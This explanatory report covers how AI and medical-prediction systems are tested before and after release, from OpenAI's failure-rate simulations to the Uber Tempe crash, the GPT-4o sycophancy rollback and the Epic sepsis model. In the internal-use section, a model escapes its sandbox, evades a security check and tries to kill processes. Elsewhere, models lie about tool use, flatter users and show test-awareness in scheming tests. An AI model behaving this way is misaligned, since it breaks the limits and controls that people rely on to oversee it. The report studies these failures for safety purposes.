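Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15. Some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so forecasts that rank them roughly correctly will have a high correlation with the real rates even if they don't show whether a new model is better or worse than the old one.

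The researchers therefore also checked whether the simulation correctly predicted if a failure's rate would rise or fall from one release to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The older tests cover only disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism. In 13 cases, the real rate of such a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

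Three of the older tests' six mistakes on large changes concerned extremism. The tests found no extremist content from any of the models, so they could not show whether the rate had gone up or down. In real use, the rate rose about 18-fold with one release, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

The audit would also have caught a new kind of failure before release, though the researchers confirmed this only afterwards. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which they call calculator hacking. It was the only significant new misbehaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

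### Where the forecasts did badly

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption (p = 0.66). It was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would give. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less.

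This also limits the usefulness of the 92% figure. The researchers could select the large changes only after release, when they knew the real rates. A developer who sees a forecast before release can't be sure whether the real change will be large, where the simulation has done well, or small, where assuming no change would have been better.

The table gives four of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

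| Failure | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as the previous model. But it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when it more than tripled. The forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low. A developer who trusted that forecast might have stopped work on the problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

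The comparison with the older tests is also weaker than planned. After seeing the real rates, the researchers found a mistake in their estimates from those tests, and correcting it made the older tests look better. The simulation still came closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error that had made the forecast of unchanged rates look worse than it was.

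### What caused the errors

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This made the mix of messages correct, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated conditions.

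These conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from the real service. They have since fixed this, but have not yet shown that the fix makes a new set of ChatGPT forecasts more accurate.

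Changes in the messages mattered less in this study, but failure rates often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. Using only the most recent conversations may therefore help. It would not help much if a new model had a new tool, because old conversations contain few requests that would make the model use it. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it may miss failures that develop as a user and a model respond to each other.

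Grading mistakes are harder to notice because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If they missed half of all invented facts in both, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate.

Some failures are too rare to find reliably by simulation. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rarer events in stages. Researchers find the prompts that produce the worst answers, generate variations of them, keep the variations that produce the worst answers, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three stages,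 the final behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. But the prompts come from an artificial source, so the result does not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### Whether the model can tell

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In one study, researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify which records of conversations and tasks came from tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

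They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its behavior. Such signs appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming. Broader reasoning about oversight appeared in about 0.1% of both real and simulated conversations, and in 62% of the scheming tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that reveal other tests, at least for this model and ordinary chat.

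Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests to other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with a coding agent. When a third model was shown a real record and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

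### The test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On 100,000 of these, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

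*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that public chats revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. This is encouraging for outside auditors, because the chats came from people using much older models that did not have the problem. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the others. About two-thirds of the public chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

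## Limited trials and the decision to release

Replaying old conversations can't show how people will respond to a new system, because the people in them were responding to an old one. Developers can find out through limited trials, in which a prototype handles new cases under conditions meant to limit any damage. The table shows four kinds of trial that the clinics and their supplier might run.

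| Trial | What happens | What it can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model labels each new message, but staff don't see the labels | Errors on current messages, faulty data connections | Nobody acts on the model's correct warnings |
| Supervised trial | A nurse sees each label and must approve it | How staff use the labels and how much time they save | The nurse approves a wrong label |
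| Limited internal use | The supplier's own employees use the software for their work | Failures in long or unusual tasks | Damage to the company's own systems |
| Release to a small share of users | A few clinics rely on the software | Rarer failures, and how patients react | Failures reach patients |

### Silent trials

A silent trial can expose problems unrelated to medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on test images from the original collection. In late 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to the doctors. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, and its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

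The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored at least 0.91 in a second silent trial. Testing on more of the original images would not have revealed the problem, because they were all JPEGs.

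Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, report a smaller drop. Their system uses a language model to read doctors' notes on cancer patients and look for six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. On 263 test notes, its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. From May to July 2025, the researchers ran it silently on 884 new notes, and its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was, but the system had earlier scored at least 0.92 on those labels too, so including them probably explains little of the drop.

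The severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the new notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to changes in the notes, which doctors had written years later, on different templates and about a wider range of cases, but they did not test this explanation. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes similar drift in a model that predicts which patients will miss MRI appointments. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over a 13-month silent trial of 5,882 appointments. The mix of appointments had changed, and so had the recorded reasons for them, which were the model's most informative input.

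*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) points out that how long a silent trial should last depends partly on how common the outcome is. In three months, the clinics would receive about 50,000 messages, and the model would mark about 15 head injuries as routine. Nurses would have to find those 15 by reading messages that the model had marked routine. There is little agreed practice for running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure.

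Silent trials don't change patients' care, so any misleading pattern that the care creates remains in the data. A silent trial of the pneumonia model, for example, would not have exposed the asthma rule, because hospitals would have kept treating patients with asthma intensively. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials to see how a model behaves under new conditions, but treats randomised trials as the way to validate its effect on patients.

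### Supervised trials and the Tempe crash

A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output either. Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff labelled 20 notes, about half of them with the system's suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%.

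Agreement between staff rose much more. On one set of notes, Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People who accept the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate better consistency from complacency.

In a supervised trial on live cases, a complacent supervisor can miss a failure. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends starting AI agents in pathology with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. Nobody can approve each turn of a self-driving test car in advance, so its supervisor has to notice a failure and step in within seconds.

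On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact.

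The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to hold off emergency braking for one second at that point, to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. Uber expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when that second began. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up from it about a second before the car hit the woman.

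The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash. But it also called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when an automated system seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Operators become more likely to miss a failure as the system improves, which resembles the prevalence effect.

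The NTSB also blamed Uber, listing inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber already knew that operators did not always watch the road, because between April 2017 and February 2018 supervisors caught 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

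Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. (The NTSB's other contributing causes were weak state oversight and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.)

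Uber had accepted weaker braking because an operator was there as a backup, without making sure the backup worked. The clinics would make the same mistake if they tolerated more errors from the software because a nurse approves every label, but never measured how many wrong labels she catches.

### Limited use inside a company

Employees can try a prototype on real work before customers see it. They can report problems quickly, and the company can withdraw access at once. But employees are unlike most customers, and an agent with access to the company's systems can do serious damage.

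OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that appeared only at this stage. The model, which OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods, had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

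In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were to post them on the website GitHub. The model got out of its sandbox and posted them there. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and knowingly evaded a security check that had blocked it. Many controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

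OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to do better. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the model and alert the user. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

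The pause shows that limited use can work as intended, but there is little evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI published no figures for the replays, and the model does not misbehave every time, even in the same situation. The replays also covered only known failures, so they can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. One miss classed as low severity was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

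Limited access did not contain all the effects either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the project had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. This did no obvious harm, but the company would have found it just as hard to take back a leaked password or a customer's private data.

### The GPT-4o update

Releasing a system to a small share of users produces far more cases than testing by employees can. If the supplier of the clinics' reply software gave a new version to 1% of its users, that version would write about 100,000 drafts a day. If one draft in 100,000 contained a dangerous dose, the error would appear about once a day, but the supplier would learn of it only if somebody noticed and complained. Companies mostly judge these trials by averages. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares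 how the two groups respond.

OpenAI ran an A/B test before it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the usual stages of review:

1. Fixed sets of tests measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality.
2. Experts on the model's behaviour spend time talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".
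3. Safety tests can block a launch. At the time, they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for invented facts and deception existed, but OpenAI used them more to track progress than to block launches.
4. A small A/B test collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Models that might pose severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, also go through further tests and red teaming.

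The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI later concluded that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A sycophantic model flatters people and tells them what they want to hear, and it can validate their doubts or encourage impulsive decisions.

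The fixed tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

According to OpenAI, some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

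Both accounts may be true, since a discussion on Slack is not a formal finding, but they imply different failures. In OpenAI's version, the reviewers sensed a problem without quite recognising it, while in the employees' version they recognised it and the company didn't act.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it launched the model because trial users had liked it. It has since described this as "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also treats the release as premature.

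The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

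The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this problem, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The company said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

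OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, includes a new sycophancy test. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on it and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot in October 2025, and its system card for GPT-5.1 the next month also covers early measurements of emotional reliance among real users.

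These results can't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of a tester's doubt, which was the more demanding promise. The pause in 2026 is some evidence that OpenAI acts on what its staff observe. But by then the staff had seen the model break specific rules, whereas GPT-4o's testers had at most an opinion about its manner. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

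### Weighing a doubt against good numbers

A good score is evidence against a suspected failure only if the failure would have lowered the score. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so the favourable result gave the company little reason to dismiss its testers' doubts.

Suppose a company releases 200 updates over several years, and ten of them have a serious fault in behaviour. Its testers complain that an update feels off for six of the ten faulty updates and 19 of the 190 sound ones. An update that draws a complaint therefore has a 24% chance of being faulty. If sound and faulty updates are equally likely to win an A/B test, a win leaves that chance at 24%. If faulty updates win 80% of the time because users enjoy the fault, and sound ones win 50% of the time, a win raises it to about 34%.

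Whether to delay an update depends on how the harm of a delay compares with the harm of releasing a fault. Suppose a delay does one unit of harm and releasing a faulty update does ten. Delaying all 25 updates that drew complaints would do 25 units of harm and prevent 60, provided that the testers find the six faults in the extra time. But if the testers complained about half of all sound updates, the company would delay 101 updates, doing 101 units of harm to prevent the same 60. A company can learn how often its testers' complaints point to real faults by recording each complaint and checking whether the update turned out to be faulty.

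People can also overestimate how much trouble false alarms will cause. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay in emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms. It was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the delay may still have been necessary at 45 mph, but the result suggests that Uber could have driven more slowly instead of delaying the braking. The harm from a missed failure depends partly on whether the company can undo it. OpenAI could withdraw its update in about a day, but it could not take back the advice that people had already received.

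A short delay is most useful if testers spend it measuring the problem they suspect. The GPT-4o testers could have written 100 messages proposing bad ideas, such as the soggy cereal cafe, and counted how often the old and new versions praised the ideas. This might have taken an afternoon, and a large difference would have been much harder to overrule than the testers' impressions.

### Release criteria and the authority to stop

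When release criteria are set before the results arrive, reviewers don't have to argue against an attractive number, but a badly chosen criterion can pass a useless system. Kwong and colleagues chose their kidney model's cutoff to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because misses would do the most harm. In the failed silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so it caught all the obstructed ones. A rule whose only requirement was 90% sensitivity would have approved it. The clinics would need limits on both needless alerts and missed emergencies, and a separate limit for any failure as serious as the head injuries.

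The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be tested against thresholds set in advance. This rule and the Act's rule on human oversight were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed both, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The oversight rule covers systems in use, so it does not determine who inside a company can stop a release.

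Criteria cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and a person has to decide about the rest. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* leaves the clinical team to decide whether a model has done well enough in its silent trial. Because clinicians will have to work with the model, they have a stronger reason to be careful than a manager whose success depends on the launch. When OpenAI prepared the GPT-4o update, the head of ChatGPT oversaw it, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

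After the crash, Uber made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. It also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee ask the company to suspend testing. This is weaker than letting employees suspend testing themselves, but if every employee could block a release indefinitely, a large company might release very little. A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer impose a short pause and have someone who is not responsible for the launch date decide whether to extend it. Under that rule, the nurse who found the three head injuries could have held back the clinics' software for a few days, even though its 99% accuracy exceeded the 98% in the contract.

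## Why failures go unnoticed after release

If the clinics release their message-sorting software with the new rule for patients on blood thinners, any dangerous failure the review missed can harm patients until somebody notices it. An engineer would respond to a crash within the hour, but a wrong label looks just like a right one. Such failures can last for years, even in software that hundreds of hospitals use every day.

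### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, so that doctors can start treatment early. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

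Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
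| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of those patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

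Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes its reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but whether it justifies the other 6,788 alerts depends on how much time each alert takes. The threshold can't explain the poor result, because raising it would reduce false alarms but could only increase misses, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since a later version that hospitals could tune did better.

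Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

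Later tests of this first version support that explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data recorded before patients received treatment or medical tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and its median warning time was zero minutes.

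Everyday use was unlikely to reveal any of this. When the model missed a case, a doctor usually diagnosed the patient anyway, and nobody had a reason to look up the score. When it flagged a patient whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis, it seemed to be right. Staff saw the false alarms, but they expect some from any warning system. To find the 67%, somebody had to compare scores with diagnoses over thousands of stays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

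### When the inputs change

Software can start to fail even if nobody changes it. Suppose the clinics' rule recognises blood thinners by name, and doctors begin to prescribe a new one that isn't on the list. The rule misses messages from patients who take it, so those messages go to the model, which may mark a head injury as routine, as it did before the clinics added the rule. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it receives in use.

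A model can perform worse when it moves to another hospital, just as it can over time. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each system, they found the cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

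| Health system | AUC | Cutoff that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and staff would have noticed only that the system raised few alerts. Improvements also spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

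More testing before release can reduce this problem but can't rule it out. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "model gap" for the difference between the conditions developers assume in testing and the real ones. Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct holds only under the assumed conditions. In their example, a program passes its tests and runs well until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. That failure would at least produce an error message, but the failure involving the new blood thinner would not.

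### When the right answer comes late or never

The clinics receive about 550 messages a day. If they learn what happened to patients from hospital records that arrive 90 days later, the software will have sorted about 49,000 more messages before they can check the first day's labels. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a prediction was right. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis from signs of organ damage together with orders for antibiotics and for a culture, a laboratory test for infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore didn't count as a sepsis case. If the model had also given that patient a low score, the study would have recorded a correct prediction. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects all automatic labelling of sepsis. Reading the charts would catch some of these cases, but few hospitals could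 do that for 200,000 encounters.

### When a decision removes the evidence

A system's output can also determine which outcomes people can observe. Suppose a lender's model rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants. The lender can follow the other 700, and if only 5% of them default, the model looks excellent. It would look just as good if all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, because they never received loans. In medicine, doctors can't observe what a treatment would have done for a patient who was refused it. Similarly, the pneumonia model's data didn't show how dangerous asthma was, because patients with asthma had received intensive care.

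Sepsis alerts can affect the diagnoses used to measure their accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert becomes more likely to count as correct. But if early antibiotics prevent organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues warn that the first effect may have inflated their results. They think it was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on those alerts for patient care.

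A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its model rejects and see how many repay. A hospital can't withhold treatment to test a model, but it can have a doctor examine a random sample of patients with low scores.

### When each person sees too few cases

Suppose the software has another failure that sends 60 urgent messages a year from 30 clinics to the slow queue. Each clinic then averages two misrouted messages a year, probably handled by different nurses. A nurse who discovers one will correct it and may reasonably attribute it to bad luck.

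Low error rates are hard to judge even for someone who reads every output. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that language models wrote from medical consultations. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, and the omission rate was 3.45%.

If a note has 20 sentences and the inventions are spread independently, about 74% of notes contain none. A doctor who carefully checks one note will therefore probably find nothing invented, and may check the next one less carefully. If an update doubled the rate of invention, 55% of notes would contain none. Among ten notes, the doctor would find inventions in about three before the update and four or five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 1,000 notes, the number containing inventions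 would rise from about 256 to 449, which anyone who counted would notice. Omissions are even harder to spot, because every sentence in the note may be true. To find one, the doctor would have to remember what the patient had said or listen to a recording.

Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because it was common and they could recognise it without help. A failure that is rare or takes an expert to recognise won't produce many complaints.

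### When nobody has the job of looking

Somebody could collect those 1,000 notes and count the errors, but many organisations haven't given anyone that job. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) describes a survey of 101 US quality and technology leaders, in which 37% of enterprises running AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality. The sample is small, and one of the survey's two sponsors, QualiZeal, sells software testing and so has an interest in finding such gaps, but a figure this high would not be surprising.

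Even people who have the job may not have enough time for it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a simple condition for meaningful review:

V × L ≤ C

Suppose a system produces V outputs per period, a proper review of each takes time L, and reviewers have total time C. They can properly review every output only if VL ≤ C. If each output has probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect an error with probability d, the organisation learns of Vpd errors on average and never learns of the other Vp(1 − d).

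Suppose 1% of the clinics' draft replies contain an error, and nurses can review up to 10,000 drafts a month and catch every error in the drafts they review. If there are 10,000 drafts a month, they find all 100 errors. If the number grows to 40,000 and the nurses still review 10,000, they find 100 errors and miss 300, but a manager who watches the monthly count of known errors will see no change.

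Reviewers could instead skim all 40,000, but spending less time on each can also make review less reliable. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Naito's paper is mainly a theoretical argument about fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and scientific papers, though the arithmetic of missed errors applies more widely. The paper's limit on capacity is an untested hypothesis.

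Surveys suggest that many organisations do learn of failures their tests missed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's survey of 140 people in August 2026. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or language model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past 12 months. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's October survey, 42% of respondents who test before release said failures had got past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers.

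These figures are weak evidence about how common such failures are. The August respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they may not represent businesses in general. The figures also count an organisation with one failure in a year the same as one with fifty. An organisation that never checks its systems after release can truthfully report that it knows of no failures, even if its systems have failed.

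### When the measurements stay normal

Sometimes people monitor a system, but its failure doesn't change what they measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives an example from language model training, in which a widely used software library contained a mistake in the calculation of how to adjust the model. The usual charts still showed steady improvement, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification.

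Bajaj also classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. One person assembled this small collection, and it includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not a machine learning system. The true share is probably higher, because an incident can't enter a public record until somebody has discovered it. (The paper's full set of 50 cases also contains 14 composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns of failure in companies.)

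Computer code is a useful place to study silent failures because researchers can apply a second kind of test. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave programming tasks to seven agent systems and checked the results in four steps:

1. The code had to be valid Python.
2. It had to pass the available functional tests.
3. A security scanner searched it for known weaknesses.
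4. A scoring formula looked for risky combinations, such as input from a user reaching a command that can control the computer.

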